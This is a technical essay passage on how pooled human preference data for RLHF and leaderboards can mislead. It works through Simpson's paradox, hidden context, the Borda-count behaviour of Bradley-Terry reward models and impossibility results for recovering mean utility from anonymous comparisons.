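If the split figures are the right ones, the repair is to apply the same group shares to both options. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) do this for the kidney data in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*. Of the 700 patients, 51 per cent had small stones and 49 per cent had large ones, which gives

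- open surgery: 0.51 × 93.1 + 0.49 × 73.0 = 83.3 per cent
- keyhole surgery: 0.51 × 86.7 + 0.49 × 68.8 = 77.9 per cent.

Open surgery now leads by 5.4 points. With a different mix of small and large stones, its lead would be between 4.3 points (if every patient had large stones) and 6.4 points (if every patient had small ones).

When each option is ahead in some groups, the weight given to each group can decide which option wins. The developer could weight each group by its share of the chatbot's expected users, or give extra weight to a group whose needs are more urgent. Either choice needs a reason from outside the ratings.

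Reweighting also requires a record of which group each rating came from. Suppose the developer kept only the totals of 273 and 289. Those totals could equally have come from a test in which each style had 175 lenient and 175 strict raters, with detailed answers winning 150 and 123 comparisons and brief answers winning 158 and 131. Brief answers would then be better with both groups. Since the same totals are compatible with different best choices, they aren't enough to decide which style to use. Even with a record of the groups, the developer can reweight only if each group judged both styles. If no strict rater had seen a brief answer, the success rate of brief answers with strict raters would be missing.

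The labels must also cover the differences that matter. Bottou and colleagues warn that we can't fully trust split figures unless we have accounted for every such variable, and they recommend random assignment instead. If the developer had assigned raters to styles at random, the two styles would have had similar shares of lenient and strict raters, even if nobody had recorded which raters were lenient.

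Developers can sometimes estimate a missing label. Systems that recommend products learn mainly from items they have already shown to people, so later tests tend to favour models that promote the same items. Jadidinejad and colleagues estimated how likely the old system was to show each item, grouped the ratings by that likelihood, and weighted the groups by size. They checked the method on music and clothing data, where users had also rated random items. Its ranking matched the one from random items better than the standard test's did, by 14 per cent for music and 40 per cent for clothing.

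### Reversals in real ratings and leaderboards

There seems to be no documented case in human preference votes, or on a leaderboard of language models, where one option leads in every recorded group but loses overall. The closest case comes from advertising, where Bottou and colleagues measured how often people clicked the second advertisement on 4,000 pages of Bing search results.

| Predicted clicks on the first advertisement | Second ad predicted to do badly | Second ad predicted to do well | All pages |
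|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.1% | 18.1% | 6.2% |
| High | 4.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |

Overall, people clicked the second advertisement more often when the first was strong, but within each group, a strong first advertisement went with fewer clicks on the second. Bottou and colleagues think this probably happened because people looking for something to buy click more on all advertisements. This is a true reversal, though the gaps are again small enough to be chance, and a click is only rough evidence of what someone prefers.

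Other papers use the term more loosely. Jadidinejad and colleagues found that one film recommender beat another in the standard test, by 0.373 to 0.369, but lost by 0.339 to 0.350 on the group containing 99 per cent of the ratings. It won easily on the remaining 1 per cent, so neither model led in both groups. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies the term to harmful side effects of training that appear in ambiguous situations but are hidden by overall scores. An average can hide harm to one group without reversing the result in every group.

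The best-known public votes on language models come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Its users see answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the one they prefer, which protects each direct comparison from Simpson's paradox. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 of these votes and found that rankings depend heavily on the topic. The model minimax-m1 came 19th overall but first in mathematics. None of the eight Claude models reached the overall top 20, though three were in the top five for data processing. In these examples the topics disagree with each other, but the pooled ranking doesn't reverse a result that holds in every topic. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose their own topic weights.

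A reversal could happen on the site, because its overall ranking combines votes from different periods. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the share of prompts in English fell from over 80 per cent in April 2023 to nearly 50 per cent in January 2025, so a model withdrawn early has faced different prompts from a recent one. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the final ranking of the other three changed when one model was withdrawn before the mix of tasks shifted. But the simulated models had different strengths on the two tasks, so this too isn't a case of one model leading on every kind of task and losing overall.

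Voters have also become stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked pairs of models that hadn't changed. On English prompts, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. Ranking models by how rarely voters call both answers bad would therefore underrate newer models, because their voters have been stricter. Asking which of two answers is better is less vulnerable to this change, because the same voter judges both.

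Researchers can correct for language and topic, which they can read from the prompts. Correcting for who voted is harder. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the votes are anonymous and include no demographic information, so the prompt's language is the only label available for grouping voters. That label can't separate lenient voters from strict ones who write in the same language.

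## A chatbot trained on the pooled choices of groups that want different things

In the test of detailed and brief answers, lenient and strict raters preferred the same style, so reweighting the ratings could suit both groups, but no weighting suits groups that want opposite things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company trains it by RLHF on customers' feedback, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This makes its answers slightly better for most students, but low-income students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

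### Income as hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues give only one figure, that perhaps 80 per cent of the users are high-income. Suppose the grant information is worth 10 points to a low-income student, and a high-income student would gain 1 point from seeing something else instead.

| | Share of users | Answer with grant information | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income students | 20% | 10 | 0 |
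| High-income students | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Mean utility | | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Share of comparisons won | | 20% | 80% |

With these numbers, the answer with grant information has the higher mean, and it would still have the higher mean as long as low-income students gained more than four times what high-income students lost. But each student only chooses between two answers, so the pooled data would be the same whether the information were worth 1 point or 1,000 to low-income students.

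A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives the answer without grant information a reward 1.39 points higher. The parameter β sets how strongly training pursues this reward. If the original chatbot mentioned the grant half the time, the trained chatbot mentions it 20 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 1.5 per cent of the time when β is 3.

Recruiting more low-income raters would help only if they became a majority. A sample with 60 per cent high-income students would still favour leaving the grant out, even if 60 per cent of users were high-income students.

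Siththaranjan and colleagues call the students' income hidden context, their term for anything that affects a person's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. It can also be the rater's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention or the question the rater was answering. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. The data then show only how often u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z) across all values of z, with ties counting as half.

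They tested the last of these on a public dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful response for half of the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both halves, without labels showing which question the raters had answered. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response.

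| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful response scored higher | Agreement with raters on which response was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response to a quarter of the jailbreaks. So hiding the question made the model's choices worse. But almost any way of mixing the two sets of answers would probably give a result between those from each set alone, so the experiment doesn't show which one the model used.

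### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

The answer to that is a theorem. Fix one prompt, and let D(z) be the probability of drawing response z when the developer picks responses to compare. The Borda score of a response y is its average share of votes against a randomly drawn response:

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) × (share of raters who prefer y to z).

If the draw is y itself, it counts as half a vote. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as Borda scores do. In the proof below, σ is the logistic function.

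1. The model predicts that a share σ(r(y) − r(z)) of raters will prefer y to z, where r is the fitted score.

2. Raising r(y) slightly changes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the recorded answers, which fitting maximises. For each rival z, the change is proportional to the actual share of raters who prefer y to z minus the predicted share.

3. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) can help, so these differences must cancel out when we add them up over all rivals, weighted by D(z). This gives Σ D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y). The model may be wrong about every single pair, but it must get each response's average share of votes right.

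4. Let f(t) = Σ D(z) × σ(t − r(z)), which is the average share that the model predicts for a response with score t. This function is the same for every response, and it always rises with t. Step 3 says that f(r(y)) = Borda(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score.

The holiday votes illustrate step 3. The two predicted shares for the city, 62 and 72 per cent, were both wrong, but their average matched the true share of 67 per cent.

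Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, and note that several later authors rediscovered or restated it. Most of them assumed that a single set of scores generated the results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the Borda result to RLHF and to raters with hidden context, whose pooled answers may not fit any single set of scores. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) observe that developers end up using this voting rule even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

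The 2023 proof assumed that developers pick pairs uniformly at random. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any distribution D and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In both DPO and RLHF, a response's Borda score determines how much training raises its probability relative to the original model. The Borda winner therefore gets the largest proportional increase, but it may still be rare if the original model hardly ever produced it.

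### What the theorem assumes

Both responses in a pair must come from the same distribution D. Otherwise, each response is compared against a different mix of alternatives, and the function in step 4 differs between responses. That is why a Bradley–Terry model could rank model X above model Y in the earlier example, although Y had won more of its games.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. Real reward models must score responses that nobody has rated, so they calculate every score from one shared set of parameters. This can break even the Pareto principle. Suppose a crude reward model can only multiply a response's length by some number, and every rater puts a 1,000-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer last. The best fit rewards length, because that gets both comparisons with the 1,000-word answer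 right. It then ranks the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, although every rater prefers the 100-word one. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that such reversals can happen with any reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and a later result that extends this to richer models.

Some developers also take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote. The grant answer loses under both rules.

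### When this order differs from average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters choose without error, a response's Borda score is an average of percentiles. Each rater's percentile for a response is the share of possible responses they like less, and the Borda score averages these shares over all raters. Mean utility averages the raters' utilities instead.

Percentiles compress extreme preferences. Suppose a rater's utilities for all possible responses follow a bell curve. Raising a response's utility from average to one standard deviation above average moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. A second standard deviation adds 14 percentile points, and a third adds 2. So a response that a low-income student urgently needs gets little more credit than one the student likes a lot.

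Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two orders agree if people disagree about every response in the same way. They assume that each response's utility is its mean plus a random deviation, and that the deviations are independent, follow the same distribution for every response and make near-ties possible. Ordinary rating errors may come close to meeting these conditions. The grant answer doesn't, because it splits richer and poorer students far more than, say, advice on essay deadlines would.

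Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the orders can differ even when no majority prefers the worse response. An example with three responses is enough to show this.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 40% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean utility | 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Average share of votes against the other two | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has the highest mean and beats both rivals by 60 per cent to 40. In every pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher mean. But B has the highest Borda score, because it gets 40 per cent of the votes against A and all of them against C.

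A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed that fitted scores follow the Borda count when it ranks options differently from mean utility. The options were numbered from 0 to 1. For options below 0.8, everyone's utility was the option's number. For the rest, it was either double the number or zero, with equal chances, depending on a hidden variable. Mean utility therefore equals the option's number throughout and is highest at 1. But the Borda count drops from about 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 at 0.8, and the fitted scores dropped in the same place.

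### Summaries that nobody loves

In Shirali and colleagues' examples, raters sometimes mistakenly choose the option they like less. Each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing an option they prefer by 1 point 73 per cent of the time and one they prefer by 3 points 95 per cent of the time. In the main example, three equally common types of reader judge short, medium and long summaries.

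| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average share of votes against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest mean reward but the highest Borda score. When readers compare a medium summary with a long one, type A chooses medium only 5 per cent of the time, while types B and C each choose it 73 per cent of the time, for an average of 50.3 per cent. A's preference is three times as strong as B's or C's, but A's vote share is only about twice as far from an even split (45 percentage points, against 23 each for B and C), so the two weak preferences narrowly outweigh the strong one. The same happens in the comparison with short summaries, with A and B swapped.

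The fitted score for medium summaries is only 0.013 above the others. If the original model wrote medium and long summaries equally often, training on the fitted scores would make medium ones only 1.14 times as likely as long ones, even with a β of 10. Training on the mean rewards with the same β would make long summaries 28 times as likely as medium ones. Most of the loss in this example therefore comes from failing to favour long and short summaries, rather than from promoting medium ones.

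The result also depends on how many errors people make. If readers made more errors, so that each gap in reward had half its effect on their choices, medium would get 47.6 per cent of the votes against each rival and come last. If they made no errors, it would get 67 per cent. The mean rewards are the same in all three cases.

Shirali and colleagues call this effect "mediocrity promotion", but the name fits only if average reward is the right standard. Under maximin, medium is the best choice, because it gives every type 1 while each of the others leaves two types with 0. They reply that comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's rewards. For example, subtracting 100 from each of type A's rewards would change the maximin choice from medium to long without changing any data. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem. This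 is a good reason not to calculate maximin from comparisons alone, but it doesn't show that a developer with other evidence about who was worst off would be wrong to use maximin.

Using average reward also requires assuming that people who choose more consistently care more. In this model the unit of reward comes from how consistently people choose, so someone who picks long summaries 98 times out of 100 counts as caring more than someone who picks them 73 times, even though the second person may have been less consistent only because they were tired.

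### Results that depend on which responses people compare

Borda scores depend on D, the developer's choice of which responses to compare. Shirali and colleagues show that a small change in D can change the winner, using an example in which two equally common types of user judge three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
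| Mean reward | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Response 2 has the highest mean. It also beats response 1 directly, but only by 50.2 per cent to 49.8. Against response 3, response 1 gets 57 per cent of the votes and response 2 gets 52. Which of the two has the higher Borda score therefore depends on how often response 3 is drawn. If the other two are drawn equally often, response 2 scores higher when response 3 makes up less than about 3.7 per cent of the responses, and response 1 scores higher when it makes up more. Collecting more data doesn't remove this dependence.

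This violates Arrow's independence condition, because the ranking of responses 1 and 2 depends on how often a third one appears. A language model can cause this by accident. Suppose the pool contains 49 copies each of responses 1 and 2 and two copies of response 3. If the model then generates two more paraphrases of response 3, response 1 now wins, though nobody's preferences have changed and the pool contains no new ideas. Halpern and colleagues expect this to become a larger problem as models get better at writing fluent variants of the same answer. One proposed correction gives less weight to responses that have many near-duplicates, but someone still has to define which responses count as near-duplicates.

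Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to find out how often sampling could matter with real opinions. They grouped respondents by party leaning and inferred each group's rewards from how often its members chose each option. They then calculated the Borda ranking with all options equally likely to appear in a comparison, and looked for the smallest change in those likelihoods that would alter the ranking.

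A change in sampling could have altered the order of the options for 306 questions, or 20 per cent, and the top option in 136 of them. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling from some options to others was enough to alter the order. For the other 1,213 questions, no change in sampling would have altered the order as long as every option still appeared.

For one question, 5,101 people rated how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from A ("very likely") to D ("not at all likely"). Republicans made up 45 per cent of the sample, Democrats 48 per cent and people with neither leaning 7 per cent. With equal sampling, the Borda count put C first, although it was each group's second or third choice. Average reward put D first, which was the Republicans' first choice and the unaligned group's second. Shifting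 20 per cent of the sampling was enough to change the Borda winner.

These results are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Each respondent picked one answer from a list, so a model generated the pairwise votes. Most of the questions also weren't about a shared choice; for example, nobody has to select one level of interest in electric cars for the whole country. Shirali and colleagues chose this question as an example of a conflict, but they report that the Borda count and average reward agree on most questions, possibly because the party groups often gave similar answers.

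The researchers also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3-8B, on conversations relabelled by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on the pooled labels matched the true average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and DPO matched it on 67.4 per cent. A corrected method that used labels from every type of user improved each result by only about 4 percentage points, so pooling probably explains a minority of DPO's errors.

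### The case for the Borda count

A developer could reasonably choose the Borda count on purpose, because it doesn't require a common scale for different people's utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of mean utilities from anonymous comparisons, so a developer with only those comparisons can't simply switch to the mean. They also warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The low-income students' strong preference deserves weight because they need the money, but someone could feel just as strongly about getting a chatbot to insult a minority.

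Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable over those that a narrower group strongly supports. The usual criticism is that this rewards bland answers. Blandness may be acceptable in a summary of a news article if the summary suits most readers, but it is a bigger drawback in creative writing, where readers may value an answer because it is distinctive.

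Whether the Borda count finds a compromise depends on which other responses are being compared. With only two responses, it is a majority vote. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90 per cent of people slightly prefer the second of two responses, by 1 to 0.5, while the other 10 per cent find it offensive and rate it −10, against 0.5 for the first. The second response has a mean reward of −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first, but it wins with 56 per cent of the votes.

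More options can help the minority. Suppose the admissions company adds an answer with one line about the Pell Grant, along with several answers on other topics. High-income students rank the answer without grant information first and the one-line mention second. Low-income students rank the one-line mention first and the answer without grant information last. If everyone chooses without error and all the answers appear equally often, the one-line mention wins when at least four other answers fall between the two in the low-income students' ranking. With four, the low-income students' five-place preference for the one-line mention (20 × 5 = 100) outweighs the high-income students' one-place preference against it (80 × 1 = 80). With three, the two answers tie.

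The Borda count then partly reflects how much the grant matters to low-income students, because it counts how many answers they prefer to the one that leaves the grant out. But the outcome depends as much on which other answers the company chose as on the students' preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters, like voters under the Borda count, can gain by misreporting their preferences. A high-income student who wants to keep the grant out could claim to prefer all four of the other answers to the one-line mention.

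## Two populations that give the same answers but are best served by different choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of mean utilities from anonymous comparisons, so replacing the Borda count wouldn't solve the problem. To see why, suppose everyone in two populations chooses between responses A and B according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Someone who prefers A by 0.5 points then picks it 62 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers B by 2.75 points picks A 6 per cent of the time.

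| | Share of people | A's utility minus B's | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 100% | +0.04 | 51.0% |
| Population 2, majority | 80% | +0.50 | 62.2% |
| Population 2, minority | 20% | −2.75 | 6.0% |
| Population 2, average | 100% | −0.15 | 51.0% |

Both populations choose A 51 per cent of the time, but A has the higher mean utility in population 1 and B has it in population 2. (The two shares differ by about 0.001 of a percentage point, and changing −2.75 to −2.7488 makes them equal.)

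If each person answers once and nobody records who they are, each answer is like the toss of a coin that lands on A 51 per cent of the time. Around 10,000 answers would make it fairly clear that a majority chooses A, but even a million would not show which population gave them. Any method for choosing from these answers picks A with the same probability in both populations, so it is right in one as often as it is wrong in the other. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove more generally that if two populations produce the same answers, any test for telling them apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

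Checking how well a model fits the answers doesn't show whether it ranks the right response first. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that comparisons determine only the share of answers that favours each option in each pair. Here, a Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 0.04 reproduces population 2's 51 per cent exactly while ranking the wrong response first.

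With three or more responses, differences between people can show up in their pooled answers, though the effect may be small. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the people give three responses utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and the other half give them 1, 2 and 4. The second response then beats the first 73.1 per cent of the time, and the third beats the second 80.6 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matches both shares has to predict that the third beats the first 91.9 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 91.7 per cent. A developer would need more than 100,000 answers on each pair to detect this gap, and would then know only that one set of scores doesn't fit everyone.

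### Why a cleverer method can't help

Shirali and colleagues prove a general result. It covers any case with at least two responses and two types of user, as long as people's chances of choosing a response change continuously with its utility. For any number of anonymous answers fixed in advance, no method can guarantee to rank the responses by mean utility even slightly more reliably than a random guess. With two responses, the main proof goes like this:

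1. Start with a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.5 points.
2. Make everyone's preference 100 times stronger, then add enough indifferent people that the original population makes up only one person in 100. The mean is still 0.5.
3. The share choosing A is now 50.5 per cent. With a factor of 10,000 instead of 100, it is 50.005 per cent. As the factor grows, the answers become almost impossible to tell from fair coin tosses.
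4. Do the same with a population in which everyone prefers B. Its answers also approach fair coin tosses.

To beat guessing in every population, a method given answers that look like coin tosses would have to pick A more than half the time and also pick B more than half the time, which is impossible. With more than two responses to rank, it would have to give every possible ranking more than an equal share of the probability, which is also impossible.

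Populations 1 and 2 give identical answers however many people respond, even though nobody in them has a preference stronger than 2.75 points. This avoids the objection that nobody has preferences 10,000 times stronger than normal.

Another proof uses Arrow's theorem. Suppose a method could recover the order of mean utilities, and a group applied it separately to each pair of options. The resulting rule would satisfy independence, because each comparison would use only the answers about that pair. It would also nearly always produce a transitive ranking, because mean utilities are ordered. A version of Arrow's theorem for rules that occasionally fail implies that such a rule must be close to a dictatorship. Ranking by mean utility is not close to one, so the method can't exist.

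Shirali and colleagues credit two earlier versions of the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved it for two options and two types of people who choose without error, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to people whose choices follow Bradley–Terry models.

A developer can avoid this result by assuming, for example, that utility differences are spread symmetrically around their mean, because the option that most people choose then also has the higher mean. *The Sign Estimator* relies on a symmetry assumption, as Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* Population 2 breaks this assumption, because a few people feel strongly one way and many feel weakly the other way. The same was true of the college applicants who needed information about the Pell Grant, and anonymous answers can't show whether a real population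 has this pattern.

### What a forced choice hides

People with no preference could also have produced some of the 51 per cent. Saravanan and colleagues separate three quantities that a forced choice between A and B mixes together. They score an answer of A as +1, B as −1 and "neither" (ties, refusals and options the person can't compare) as 0.

- The *mean direction* is the average score, which here is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02.
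- *Lasting disagreement* is the variance between people's own average scores. It is zero if everyone wavers in the same way and close to its maximum of 1 if half the people always choose A and half always choose B.
- *Hidden abstention* is the chance that a person would have answered "neither" if the form had allowed it.

They assume that someone with no answer tosses a fair coin when forced to choose. Anonymous forced choices then reveal the mean direction, but they limit the other two quantities only as follows:

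hidden abstention ≤ 1 − |mean direction|

lasting disagreement ≤ 1 − hidden abstention − (mean direction)²

Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits fits the same answers. With a mean direction of 0.02, hidden abstention can be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. If hidden abstention is 0, lasting disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.9996.

| Who is answering | Choose A | Lasting disagreement | Same person gives the same answer twice | Would abstain |
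|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers (population 1) | 51% | 0 | 50.0% | 0% |
| Population 2 | 51% | 0.20 | 60.1% | 0% |
| 51% always choose A, 49% always choose B | 51% | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| 2% always choose A, 98% have no preference | 51% | 0.02 | 51.0% | 98% |

If everyone is wavering, a developer can treat the disagreement as noise. If people are firmly split, it may be better to give them different responses. If nearly everyone has no preference, the developer could ask a better question or leave the matter open.

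Asking people the same question twice reveals lasting disagreement between them. Answers from two different people differ more often than two answers from the same person, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that this gap is exactly half the lasting disagreement. In population 2, answers differ 50.0 per cent of the time between different people and 39.9 per cent of the time when the same person answers twice. The gap of 10.1 points gives a lasting disagreement of 0.20.

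Letting people abstain reveals the other quantity. Neither remedy can replace the other, because repeated questions barely distinguish the first row of the table from the last, and an abstain option doesn't distinguish among the first three. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions that called for one of the three treatments. Their rule chose the right treatment about as often as chance when it had only anonymous answers, and became reliable only when it had both repeated answers and an abstain option. They built the simulation to satisfy their assumptions, so it confirms the mathematics but isn't evidence about real raters.

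The fair-coin assumption is generous, because if people with no preference tend to click whichever response appears first, even the mean direction becomes unreliable. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also gives a moral reason to record abstentions. It argues that a forced answer may not deserve the same authority as a decisive one, even though the two look the same in the data. The person may have felt torn over an important choice, or may have thought the choice too trivial to matter.

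An abstain option doesn't separate ties from refusals unless the form offers them as separate choices. Similarly, lasting disagreement could come from different values or from a stable difference in how people read the instructions.

### Why asking twice isn't enough

Asking each person a second time works well for telling populations 1 and 2 apart. About 150 people would usually be enough to distinguish an agreement rate of 60.1 per cent from one of 50.0. But a developer who doesn't already know that the choice is between these two populations needs more than this, as a third population shows.

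| | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of people | prefer A by 0.5 | prefer B by 0.416 |
| 20% of people | prefer B by 2.75 | prefer A by 3.175 |
| Choose A | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Same answer twice | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Choose A three times out of three | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| Mean difference in utility | −0.15 | +0.30 |

Populations 2 and 3 match on single answers and on pairs of answers from the same person, yet B is better for one and A for the other. Telling them apart takes at least three answers from each person. Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that uses two answers from the same person to estimate how much people's utility differences vary. Its input would be the same for both populations, so it couldn't rank A and B correctly in each.

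The lower bound in Aiyer and Shao's paper extends this example to any number of answers. Let p be a person's chance of choosing A. If each person answers d times, the chance of any sequence of answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. Two populations therefore give the same answers if they have the same average p, the same average p², and so on up to the average of p to the power d. But a person's utility difference is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which isn't a polynomial, so its average can differ between the two populations and even have opposite signs.

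Each further answer leaves less room for such a difference. With q standing for 1 − p, the utility difference is an infinite sum:

log(p / q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

Here p² is the chance that two answers both favour A, p³ is the chance that three do, and so on. So with d answers from each person, a developer can estimate the first d terms directly. The second term is always half the first, so a second answer from each person gives no further information about which option is ahead.

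| Answers per person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated mean difference in population 2 | +0.020 | +0.030 | +0.025 | +0.012 | −0.004 | −0.150 |

In population 2, the estimate favours A until the fifth answer and B from then on. In population 1, every term is positive, so the estimate always favours A.

### How many answers each person must give

Aiyer and Shao ask how many repeated answers a developer needs to rank options by mean utility when the smallest gap between two means is Δ. They assume that utilities lie in a known range and that each person's answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same known amount of noise.

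The obvious method is to estimate each person's utility difference from their answers, keep the estimate within the known range, and average the estimates. If someone's true difference is the largest possible, chance can make the estimate too low but never too high, which biases the average. Including more people doesn't remove this bias. It shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers from each person, so the method needs a number of answers per person that grows at least as fast as 1/Δ².

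Using the infinite sum avoids this. In one version, if a person chooses A in w out of d answers, the developer adds up 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w and subtracts 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − w) for the choices of B. Someone who chooses A four times out of five gets 2.08 − 1 = 1.08. On average, these scores equal the first d terms of the infinite sum, and the missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows. The number of answers needed per person therefore grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

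The difference is large when two options are close. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and people choose their favourite only 73 per cent of the time even when their preference is as strong as possible. By Aiyer and Shao's bound on the error, 12 answers per person are enough for a gap of 0.1 between the options, 18 for a gap of 0.01 and 24 for a gap of 0.001. The naive method's requirement would grow about a hundredfold each time the gap shrank tenfold.

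However, the logarithm doesn't show that more answers are needed when preferences can be stronger. If the strongest preference leads a person to choose their favourite 94 per cent of the time, as in population 2, the same bound gives 48 answers instead of 12 for a gap of 0.1. If there is no limit on how strong preferences can be, no fixed number of answers is enough. Someone who chooses B in all of 20 trials might prefer it by 5 points or by 50. If 1 per cent of people are like this, the population's mean differs by 0.45 depending on which figure is right.

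Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods lowers the average number of answers needed per person by choosing at random how many to use from each. Most people give only one or two, and the method gives extra weight to the rare longer runs to make up for the longer runs it skipped. The average stays constant however small the gap is, although a few people must still answer many times. In one set of simulations, it stayed between 1 and 2.24 answers per person as the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.002. The number of people still has to grow roughly as 1/Δ², because random differences between the people in the sample can hide a small gap.

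Existing data rarely contain enough repeated votes from the same person. Aiyer and Shao report that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average. The method also needs each person to compare the same two models on the same task more than once, so votes on different prompts aren't enough.

A developer who can sort people into types may not need repeated answers from each person. If the data recorded whether each person belonged to population 2's majority or minority, one answer per person would give the two groups' choice rates, 62.2 and 6.0 per cent. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these rates to differences of 0.5 and −2.75.

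### Asking people to pick the best of three

Repeated questions show how firmly people hold one preference, but a developer may also need to know which preferences go together. Suppose A and B are two detailed answers and C is a brief one. In one population, people's utilities for the three are unrelated. In another, the utilities for A and B have a correlation of 0.9, so people who like one detailed answer usually like the other. If all three answers have the same average utility and spread, people in both populations split 50–50 on every pair.

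*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general when utilities follow a joint normal distribution. With three or more options, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise results. But if people choose the best of three options, their choices determine the correlations.

| | A is best | B is best | C is best |
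|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated utilities | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A and B correlated | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45.0% |

A and B now compete for the same people, so C wins more often. We can also combine these figures with pairwise choices to calculate the share of people who hold each complete ranking. For example, everyone who prefers B to C either puts B first or ranks the options ABC. The share who rank them ABC is therefore the share who prefer B to C minus the share who pick B out of three. This recovers some of the information that pairwise tallies lost by separating each voter's answers.

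The correlations matter if the chatbot can show two answers and let the user pick. Utilities here are scaled so that each answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When utilities are unrelated, users get an average utility of 0.56 from whichever of two answers they prefer. When A and B are correlated, showing A and C still gives 0.56, but showing A and B gives only 0.18, because someone who dislikes one will probably dislike the other. A developer with only pairwise votes would have no reason to choose A and C over A and B.

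However, best-of-three choices don't solve the problem of populations 1 and 2. The theorem assumes a bell curve, which is symmetric, so it also assumes that the majority's choice has the higher mean. It leaves unknown the overall scale of utility and anything that makes a person like every option more.

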